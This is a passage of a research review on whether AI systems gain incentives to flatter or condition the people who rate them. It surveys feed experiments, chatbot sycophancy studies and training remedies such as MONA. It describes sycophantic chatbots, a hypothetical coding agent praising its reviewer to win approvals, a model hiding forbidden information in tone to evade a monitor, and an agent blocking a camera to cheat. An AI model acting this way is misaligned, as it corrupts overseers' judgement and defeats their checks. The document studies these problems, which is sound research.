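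The result depended on which feed people started with. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X 0.14 standard deviations more, and their views on policy and current news became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party loyalty and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. None of these attitudes changed among people who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one.

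Gauthier and colleagues traced part of this difference to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed promoted posts by political activists and demoted posts by news organisations. People who were new to it began following more conservative activists. Those follows remained when the ranking algorithm was switched off, so people would have kept seeing the activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. The difference may also have arisen because people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to a new feed. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to opt into. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but not for personality.

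The asymmetry may help explain some well-known null results. Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. Political attitudes did not change when feeds were chronological, left out reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the participants had already chosen whom to follow under the old ranking. That seems plausible, but nobody has run the opposite experiment on Meta's platforms, moving people who have never had a ranked feed onto one.

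Another approach keeps the ranked feed but moves particular posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder X as people read it. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. For seven days of the ten-day study, the extension showed some of the 1,256 participants far fewer of these posts and others somewhat more. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees in people who saw fewer hostile posts and cooled by 2.5 degrees in people who saw more. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges that only just exclude zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States, though each is also only about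 two degrees out of 100. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

A larger and much longer experiment than Piccardi's found a similarly small effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the systems favoured posts that might appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and one added news from reliable sources. Together they reduced an index of partisan hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side. The extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal ranking on their phones. A platform that changed its ranking for everyone might get a larger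 effect.

Feeds can therefore move some political attitudes a little, under some conditions. But these experiments provide very little evidence about reward. When people's views did change, they changed after the ranking altered what they read, which could happen to someone who never posts or receives a like. An AI agent could similarly influence the imaginary code reviewer by choosing which test results to show her, without rewarding any of her decisions.

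### Does the ranking system gain by changing people?

A ranking system has an influence incentive if changing its users raises its score. The clearest example comes from LinkedIn, where the change was in how much people posted. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe a system that LinkedIn used to encourage members to write more. Its designers first built a model to predict whether a member would post in the coming week. They then asked how much that probability would rise if the member received one more unit of feedback, such as a like or comment:

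feedback sensitivity = P(posts again, with one more unit of feedback) − P(posts again, with current feedback)

Suppose one extra like would raise a newcomer's chance of posting again from 5% to 8%, but a popular author's only from 60.0% to 60.1%. The newcomer's sensitivity is 3 percentage points and the popular author's is 0.1. The ranking program added a bonus to a post's usual score based on its author's sensitivity, so the newcomer's post would move up in other people's feeds, where it could collect the likes that were expected to do the most to encourage posting. These figures are invented, but in the model's estimates each additional unit of feedback did usually have a smaller effect than the one before.

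The sensitivities came from ordinary records, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors could have distorted them. But they also tested the system in live experiments and report that members posted significantly more, with no loss to readers. The company deliberately reinforced posting by measuring how people respond to rewards and directing the rewards to where they would change behaviour most, but it did not favour one opinion over another.

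There is no comparable evidence for opinions. In theory, a recommender could score higher by shifting people's preferences. But when Piccardi and colleagues made people slightly more or less hostile, they found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings increased time on X by about 20 seconds a day and reduced it on Facebook and Reddit by similarly small amounts. If partisan hostility greatly increased engagement, these experiments should have shown it more clearly, though they could have missed a small effect or one that takes years to build up.

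In Gauthier's experiment, use of X and conservative views rose together, but the change in views may not have caused the extra use. The ranked feed contained more entertainment and more popular posts, which could have kept people on X regardless of any change in their politics. Among the reactions X's current system predicts is the chance that a user will follow an author. A follow changes what that user sees for months afterwards, so the system is at least partly scoring lasting changes in its users' behaviour. X could check in its own data whether those changes later make users more valuable to the company.

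### How a feed user differs from an overseer

The rewards on social media come mostly from other people. LinkedIn's program can show a newcomer's post to a larger audience, but it can't make anyone like it. The code reviewer's AI agent can thank her itself, every time, within a second, so it has much tighter control over the timing of her rewards. But a like may matter more to people because it comes from a colleague or a friend. None of these studies compared likes from people with praise that the recipient knew came from a machine, so we can't tell from them how much influence the agent's thanks would lose by coming from a machine.

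Feed users can also ignore a post or close the app. A reviewer has to decide about each piece of code, so she would keep receiving the agent's rewards even if they irritated her. Her employer may also count her approvals, which adds a reward that does not come from the agent.

The biggest difference is that nobody asks feed users for a careful verdict. Someone who learns that outrage gets likes and writes more of it may have succeeded at what they were trying to do. A tweet usually has no correct tone, so researchers can measure how much people's behaviour changes but not how many mistakes result. The reviewer's mistakes can be counted because her code either works or doesn't. A feed study could come closer to her situation if it rewarded people for judging whether posts were accurate and sometimes rewarded wrong answers.

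## What does an agreeing, praising chatbot do to a person's judgement?

People are more confident that they were right after talking to an agreeing chatbot than after talking to a critical one, and they rate the agreeing chatbot more highly. It is much less clear that agreement makes their judgement worse than it would have been with a neutral chatbot or none.

A chatbot that agrees with whatever the code reviewer already thinks wouldn't push her towards approving or rejecting. It could still make her come back to it or feel surer of her first opinion, and most of the research looks at one of these two effects.

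### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with human advisers. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that newspaper columnists or Reddit users had already answered. GPT-4o then labelled each reply by whether it endorsed what the person had done or planned to do, and the researchers calculated:

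action endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

They report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, but the 49 is a difference in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the counts in a preprint with the same title. The human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time and the models 77–94% of the time, averaging 87%. The models therefore took the user's side more than twice as often, a gap of 48 points. The 49 appears to be an average of this gap and the results of two other tests, 51% and 47%.

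The 51% is how often the models sided with the poster across 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts whose posters had lost the vote, so the human figure is zero by design and any disagreement with the voters counts against the models. The result held up when the researchers used other people's judgements as the baseline. The 47% is how often the models endorsed statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and has no human comparison.

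The formula also leaves out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority for nearly every model and for the human advisers. Across all replies counted in the preprint, people explicitly endorsed the user's actions 12% of the time, GPT-4o 19% and GPT-5 39%. Two smaller models did so about as often as people, or less often. So most of the models were more agreeable than people, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how one treats neutral replies.

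These models date from 2025 or earlier. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent a standard set of opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

### What agreement does to someone in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

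The table shows how far the people who received agreement differed from those who received criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about the dispute than the chatbot did. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

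People the chatbot agreed with rated its replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the chatbot somewhat more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, though nobody tracked whether they did.

The social media studies left open whether approval loses its influence when people know it comes from a machine. In the second experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the text was the same. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but the label did not significantly change how much agreement affected their judgement. A warm, chatty reply also had about the same effect as a machine-like one. Being told they were right seems to have influenced people more than friendliness did. If that holds in other settings, the code reviewer's judgement may be more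 vulnerable to the agent's agreement than to its thanks.

### Agreement compared with what?

The critical chatbot in these experiments was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the differences in the table combine the effects of flattery and harsh criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they didn't use a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

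Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, with a second model removing any validating language from its replies before users saw them. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or see the other side less well, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng's results, because blaming someone else isn't quite the opposite of admitting fault. But it does suggest that a good part of the difference Cheng found came from criticism making people humbler.

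Conlon and Schwardmann added a comparison group that had no chatbot. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, including how to invest money, forecast the stock market and share a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean towards sharing the money and those who lean towards keeping it should end up further apart after talking to the chatbot.

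The groups ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still raised points that people had missed. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the groups to move apart.

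When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it still didn't push them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, and are misled mainly when they get more than they are used to. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did.

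These results probably differ from Cheng's partly because a chatbot can explain the odds in an investment problem, whereas in a personal quarrel it gets only one side of the story and has few facts to add. Code review is more like the investment problem, so even an agreeable AI might improve the reviewer's decisions. But the chatbot in the experiment had no stake in the choice, and an agent defending its own code could choose which facts to mention.

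Agreement can mislead even a careful thinker if it affects which evidence they see. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule and received feedback that tended either to confirm or to contradict their guesses. The prediction was that confirming feedback would raise people's confidence even if they never found the rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this work as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Players in the button game had a similar problem, since they reasoned sensibly from a misleading sample of rewards.

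### What weeks of agreement do

A single conversation can change someone's opinion, but reinforcement should change behaviour over repeated rewards. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people in four groups. In three of the groups, each person had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, depending on the group. The fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

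People's certainty stayed flat or fell slightly as the chatbot kept agreeing with them. The sycophantic group was no more certain than the neutral group and no less intellectually humble, but it reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice.

The clearer changes were in how people saw the chatbot and the people around them. The sycophantic group felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. They also became more inclined than the neutral group to ask it for advice, nearly as much as they would ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This suggests that even if the agent's agreement never made the code reviewer more confident, she might start asking it for a second opinion instead of a colleague.

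Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied a different feature, how hard a chatbot tries to form a relationship. They directly changed the internal activity of a Llama model to set its behaviour anywhere from cold and formal to warm and personal. 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

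At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Yet people felt increasingly sad when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Those who had talked to a warm version were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish liking from wanting, and in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern, with roughly one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

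This is the closest any of these trials comes to showing that a chatbot can build a habit that outlasts the pleasure, but the evidence has weaknesses. Wanting was mostly self-reported, and the rise in sadness came largely in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so they may have been sorry that the study was ending. Ibrahim's participants also felt more understood over time, while Kirk's felt less understood, which suggests that the effects depend a lot on the chatbot and the topic.

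When the trial ended, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random. A companion app could exploit this reluctance to leave by answering a goodbye with an emotional appeal to stay. The appeal would make leaving unpleasant, and the user could get relief by staying, much as a code reviewer can avoid a form by approving the code. Kirk's trial doesn't show how well such an appeal would work, because participants chose for themselves whether to say goodbye.

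Repeated exchanges can also affect judgement without any praise. Cheng and colleagues cite *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a 2025 paper by Glickman and Sharot, among the evidence that AI can entrench people's biases, especially because people don't realise how much it influences them. An AI that picked up a reviewer's biases and repeated them to her as its own opinion could entrench them in this way.

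### What people approve of in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

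One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose standard for such a short scale, because a mild case rated as moderate still counts as a match.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development. The low rate in software conversations is mildly reassuring for the code reviewer, but the researchers looked for people handing over personal decisions, not professionals approving faulty work.

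When a chatbot risked distorting someone's view of reality, it usually did so by validating what the person already believed, and seldom by inventing things. Users mostly asked for that validation and then built on it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) documents extreme cases, some of the kind that have led to lawsuits. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. The logs came from people who had been through delusional spirals, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

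Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | An example of a severe case | Approval when the potential was there | Approval when it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a government plot | Above average | Above average |
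| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Above average | Well below average |

People may give these conversations higher ratings because they enjoy being agreed with, because they want someone else to decide, or just because they got what they asked for, such as a ready-made message to an ex-partner. The data can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer.

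The last column also needs care. The researchers often identified harmful actions by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", which almost guaranteed low ratings. They identified false beliefs partly by remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. The contrast still makes sense, because someone who sends a bad message may learn within hours that it was a mistake, while someone who adopts a false belief may never find out and so has no reason to complain. A reviewer who approved faulty code would also be satisfied until the fault appeared.

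### Some people dislike flattery

The preference for agreement has limits. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, and the rest chose one of the other two. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

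People don't always prefer more flattery, either. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Kirk's participants preferred moderate warmth to the maximum. In 2025, an update to GPT-4o drew a public backlash for being too sycophantic. In about 9% of the discussions covered by *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, people raised serious concerns about flattery. Some felt ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position, and some lost faith in their own work when they realised their confidence rested on flattery. People learn nothing from praise that never varies, and it may stop being rewarding once they notice this.

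People don't always notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones, so they can recognize sycophancy when a questionnaire asks about it. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, without being told to expect a difference. Most couldn't tell the chatbots' styles apart, and many of those who did see a difference attributed it to how they had worded their own questions. A reviewer busy with a difficult piece of code would be more like these novices than like the people answering the questionnaire.

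### What would show conditioning?

A thumbs up shows that someone liked an answer, and returning to a chatbot may only show that it was useful. To show that praise had conditioned someone's judgement, researchers would have to make the praise depend on what the person decided, and none of these chatbot experiments did that. In the nearest precedent, an experiment by Brady and colleagues, likes taught people to choose outraged or neutral tweets, but those participants had an incentive to collect likes.

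A better test could use pairs of reviewers who judge the same material with the same chatbot over several weeks. The chatbot would praise the first reviewer in each pair only after she approved something. It would praise the second at the same moments, whatever she had just decided. Both would receive the same amount of praise, so they should like the chatbot about equally. Afterwards, all the reviewers would judge new material without the chatbot.

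If the first reviewers then approved more than the second, liking alone couldn't explain the difference. The first reviewers might still have taken the praise as evidence that their approvals were correct, so the researchers would need to show everyone the right answers as they went along. If the first reviewers still favored approval, that would be much stronger evidence of conditioning, especially if the preference faded gradually once the praise stopped and reversed when the chatbot began to praise rejections. The most convincing result would be the same shift in reviewers who said the chatbot's compliments annoyed them.

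## When does training give an AI a reason to influence the person who rates it?

Training gives an AI a reason to influence its rater when changing the rater would raise the AI's total score. This can happen even if every rating is sincere and the developers only want good answers. Whether influence raises the total depends on how much it lowers ratings at first, how much it raises later ones, and whether training counts those later ratings.

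### A two-round example

Suppose the software company trains its coding agent on the reviewer's verdicts, with one point for each approval. The agent submits code twice. If it describes the code plainly, she approves with probability 0.6 each time. It could instead use part of its first message to praise her recent lenient verdicts. The praise displaces useful information, so her chance of approving the first submission falls to 0.55. But it also makes her more lenient, so she approves the second submission with probability 0.8.

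| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Praise, scored on her actual verdicts | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| Praise, with round 2 scored as if nobody had influenced her | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 |

Training on one round at a time favours the plain answer, which scores 0.60 against 0.55 for praise. Training on the sum of the rounds favours praise, by 1.35 to 1.20. The code is equally good either way, so the extra 0.15 comes entirely from the change in the reviewer, which gives the AI an influence incentive. This incentive is absent in the last row of the table, and one of the proposed remedies tries to remove it in practice.

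Praise lowers the AI's reward by 0.05 in the first round and raises it by 0.20 in the second. Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number γ between 0 and 1. Praise then raises the total reward if 0.20γ is more than 0.05, so γ must be above 0.25. Even a small effect on the reviewer can be enough. If praise raised her later approvals by only 0.01 per round and the effect lasted, it would make up for the initial loss after five further rounds with no discount.

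### Where the incentive comes from

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a way to look for such incentives without knowing any of the numbers. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. A system can have an incentive to control something if a path runs from the system's decision, through that thing, to its reward. The reviewer's case contains this path:

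agent's message → reviewer's leniency → later approvals

One example is a program that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the program might earn more reward by stirring up emotions that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. A path in the diagram is therefore a reason to check the numbers. If praise raised the second-round probability only to 0.62, the arrows would be the same, but praise would total 1.17, less than the plain answer.

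The reviewer in the example judges code differently by the time she gives the second verdict. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a single, fixed scoring rule. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the score at each step depends on the person's current mental state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state.

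Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, he scores it −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one +100, so the total after three is +100. If the system is trained to maximize the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, its best strategy over three or more steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible mental states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person would give a higher long-run average score than the unchanged person ever could, a long enough training horizon always makes the change worthwhile for the system.

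### An incentive, a habit and an intention

An agent can have an incentive to praise the reviewer without ever learning to do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive, such as a recommender that changes its users' tastes. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score, and hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn this, however long it trains. Even when the incentive is not hidden, the system may fail to act on it because it is too weak a learner or never tries the behaviour. Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users concern this later step, in which training turns an incentive into behaviour.

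An AI can also influence people without gaining anything from it. The coding agent might praise the reviewer because it learned to write from millions of polite emails. Everitt and colleagues would call any resulting leniency a side effect if it did not affect the agent's reward. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that includes accidental influence. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best-scoring strategy changes the person in ways that would not have happened without the system. Researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on everything a system does but disagree about whether it has an incentive to influence people.

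Intention is harder to establish. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats influence as intentional if a system has an incentive to control something and does influence it. Engineers can apply this definition without looking inside the system. But an agent whose habit of praising its reviewer was reinforced in training would meet the definition even if it had no internal representation of the reviewer's leniency and no plan to increase it.

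*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test for something closer to what people usually mean by intention. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is evidence that training can produce something more flexible than a fixed habit. However, the test was about pleasing a grader, while the coding agent in the example gains by influencing one.

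### Does it help to train on one round at a time?

The simplest remedy is a short horizon, which means training the system only on the reward for its current action. This works in the two-round example because praise earns less reward in the first round. A short horizon also prevents the system from learning any influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows.

Training on single rounds does not remove the incentive for influence that raises approval immediately. If praise raised the reviewer's first-round approval to 0.65, an agent trained this way would learn to praise her. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A short horizon includes the click but not the lost trust, so a longer horizon removes the incentive in this case. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer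 horizons.

*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise chatbots for users' well-being, makes the same complaint about chatbot training. Raters usually compare responses within a single session, so an agreeable response can win regardless of its later effects on the user. The evidence from one deployed system is milder. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several replies to the same message, then used a preference model, trained to predict which replies people like, to choose among them. The preference model sometimes chose a reply that risked distorting the user's beliefs or decisions when a safer one was available, but it did not strongly favour such replies.

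*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes tracking how people change over months, for example whether they lose skills, and using the results in training. This would penalise harm that single ratings miss. But because training would then count an agent's effects over months, it could also reward the agent for influencing whatever was measured. If the company measured the reviewer's confidence in her own work, for instance, the agent would have a new reason to praise her.

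Selection can also lead learners with a short horizon to give up current reward for later reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which one move lowers the learner's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner trained only on its current reward should avoid this move, and without selection, learners almost always did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to choose the move, although each was still trained only on its current reward.

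The same thing could happen with the coding agent. Suppose the company runs ten versions, each with its own reviewer, and trains every version on one round at a time. Each month it keeps the versions with the highest approval rates. One version happens to praise its reviewer in every round. If the drawbacks and benefits of praise simply add up, she approves 75% of its code after the first round, compared with 60% for a version that doesn't praise its reviewer. The monthly selection favours the praising version because its earlier praise has raised its approval rate. Nobody has to plan this, and an engineer who checked only the training inside each version would find no reason for the praise.

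Selection isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also ran a form of Q-learning that ignored future rewards and involved no population. In three of five runs, it still settled on making the sacrifice 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, its sacrifices tended to coincide with the rewards from earlier ones, so it learned to associate sacrificing with higher reward.

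Their proposed fix was to keep moving the learners between copies of the game, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner came next. The company could similarly rotate its reviewers among the ten versions. Rotation mostly worked in the simple games, although with small populations and very frequent selection the learners still made the sacrifice up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, where selection produced more accurate recommenders that also changed their users' interests more. This extra change appeared only in recommenders above about 60% accuracy, so weak systems may pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

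### Scoring the reviewer as she would have been

The last row of the table uses what Farquhar and colleagues call a path-specific objective, which keeps both rounds but changes how the second one counts. The developers first decide which parts of the world are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what they should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating them. Political beliefs are one example. Training then rewards what an action achieves, except what it achieves by changing the delicate parts. If the developers treat the reviewer's leniency as delicate, praise earns 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15, less than the plain answer's 1.20.

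In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path, for 10 points. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path, for 1 point, but it takes the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason. The coding agent would likewise have no reason to make the reviewer more lenient, but it could still take advantage if she became lenient on her own.

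Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in the news simulation that Krueger's team had built. It slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop the drift. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Removing the incentive protects people only if accidental influence is fairly harmless, which the researchers say is hard to prove.

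Real training would also need an estimate of how often the reviewer would have approved the same round-two code without the praise. The company can observe only how often she approves it after being praised. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't supply the missing number, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. The company might use verdicts from a reviewer who has never worked with the agent, or a model trained on this reviewer's old verdicts. Everitt and colleagues suggest something like the second option for recommenders, where the system is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the original user. If that model has learned from users the system had already influenced, the incentive to influence users returns.

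### Who counts as uninfluenced?

Even with perfect data, it isn't clear whether the company should model the reviewer's current standards or the ones she may hold later. A model of her January verdicts will still rate code by her January standards in December, though she may have since read about a new kind of security flaw or changed her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences. If the client starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot learns to encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

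Even a fixed standard can give the system a reason to influence people. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system scored by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The company could instead estimate how the reviewer would have developed without the agent. But she also learns from working with the agent, and some of that learning is the reason for having it. Suppose that in round one the agent explains a common false alarm instead of praising her. The explanation takes up space, so her approval falls to 0.55. In round two she recognises the false alarm and correctly approves code she would otherwise have rejected, which raises her approval to 0.8. These numbers are the same as for praise, so the uninfluenced score would again be 1.15, and training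 would discourage the explanation too.

The arithmetic is the same for teaching and flattery. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that changing the story in their own examples, but not the mathematics, can make objectionable influence look desirable. They compared eight objectives, and each one either encouraged some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. When they required the system to leave a person's development unchanged, the best strategy in most of their examples was to do nothing. They also proposed allowing influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would prefer that influence to having no system. Under this rule, the system would also do nothing in Bob's case, because his original self and his conspiracy-theorist self disagree.

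Removing an AI's incentive to influence people is less drastic than banning influence. Krueger and colleagues stress that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences need not have an incentive to preserve them, so good arguments could still change people's minds. Under a path-specific objective, the coding agent may explain the false alarm, but it gets no reward for what the reviewer learns. The company could reward teaching separately by checking whether she judges code more accurately afterwards, but it would need test code that it already knew to be good or bad.

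### Approval in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, offer a different way to reward useful long-term actions. Training looks only at the current step, but the reward for that step includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

score = immediate reward + overseer's forecast

The overseer must make the forecast without seeing what follows. In the two-round example, the overseer would read the agent's first message before the reviewer gave her second verdict. The message would earn only its 0.55 if the overseer saw no value in the praise, but the overseer could forecast extra credit for a message that explained the false alarm. MONA can therefore reward teaching without rewarding flattery, provided the overseer can tell them apart.

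One experiment resembles the reviewer's situation. A language model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected each application based on its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. Under MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.

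The hidden signals came back when the researchers replaced the forecast with a trial run. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that was no longer learning, and based the score on the copy's decision. The summariser learned to sway the copy through tone. This resembles an agent's first message changing a reviewer's second verdict, although the judge here was also a model. It also explains why the overseer can't just wait to see how things turn out, since a score based on outcomes reflects whatever the agent did to produce them.

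Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA still leaves the agent an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, so it does not fix ordinary sycophancy. They also acknowledge that the agent can find a long-term trick by chance, and that MONA gives up good strategies the overseer can't understand. In January 2025 they advised against using it on existing systems, which they considered too weak and too low-stakes to justify its drawbacks. That reasoning is much less persuasive at the end of 2026.

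MONA also needs a competent overseer for every step, which in practice would often be a trained model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested trained overseers in a small grid game where an agent pushes a box into a hole and can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. MONA with a perfect overseer eliminated the cheating, and the agent did the task properly 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so the agent may have needed more training. Because it rarely completed the task, we can't tell from this result whether a trained overseer would stop a more capable agent from cheating.

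The obvious person to make the forecasts at the software company is the reviewer herself. MONA would give the agent no reason to make her more lenient for later rounds. But if she were already lenient, her forecasts would be lenient too, and training would reward the agent for code that a stricter reviewer would send back.

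## What happened when language models were trained on users' approval?

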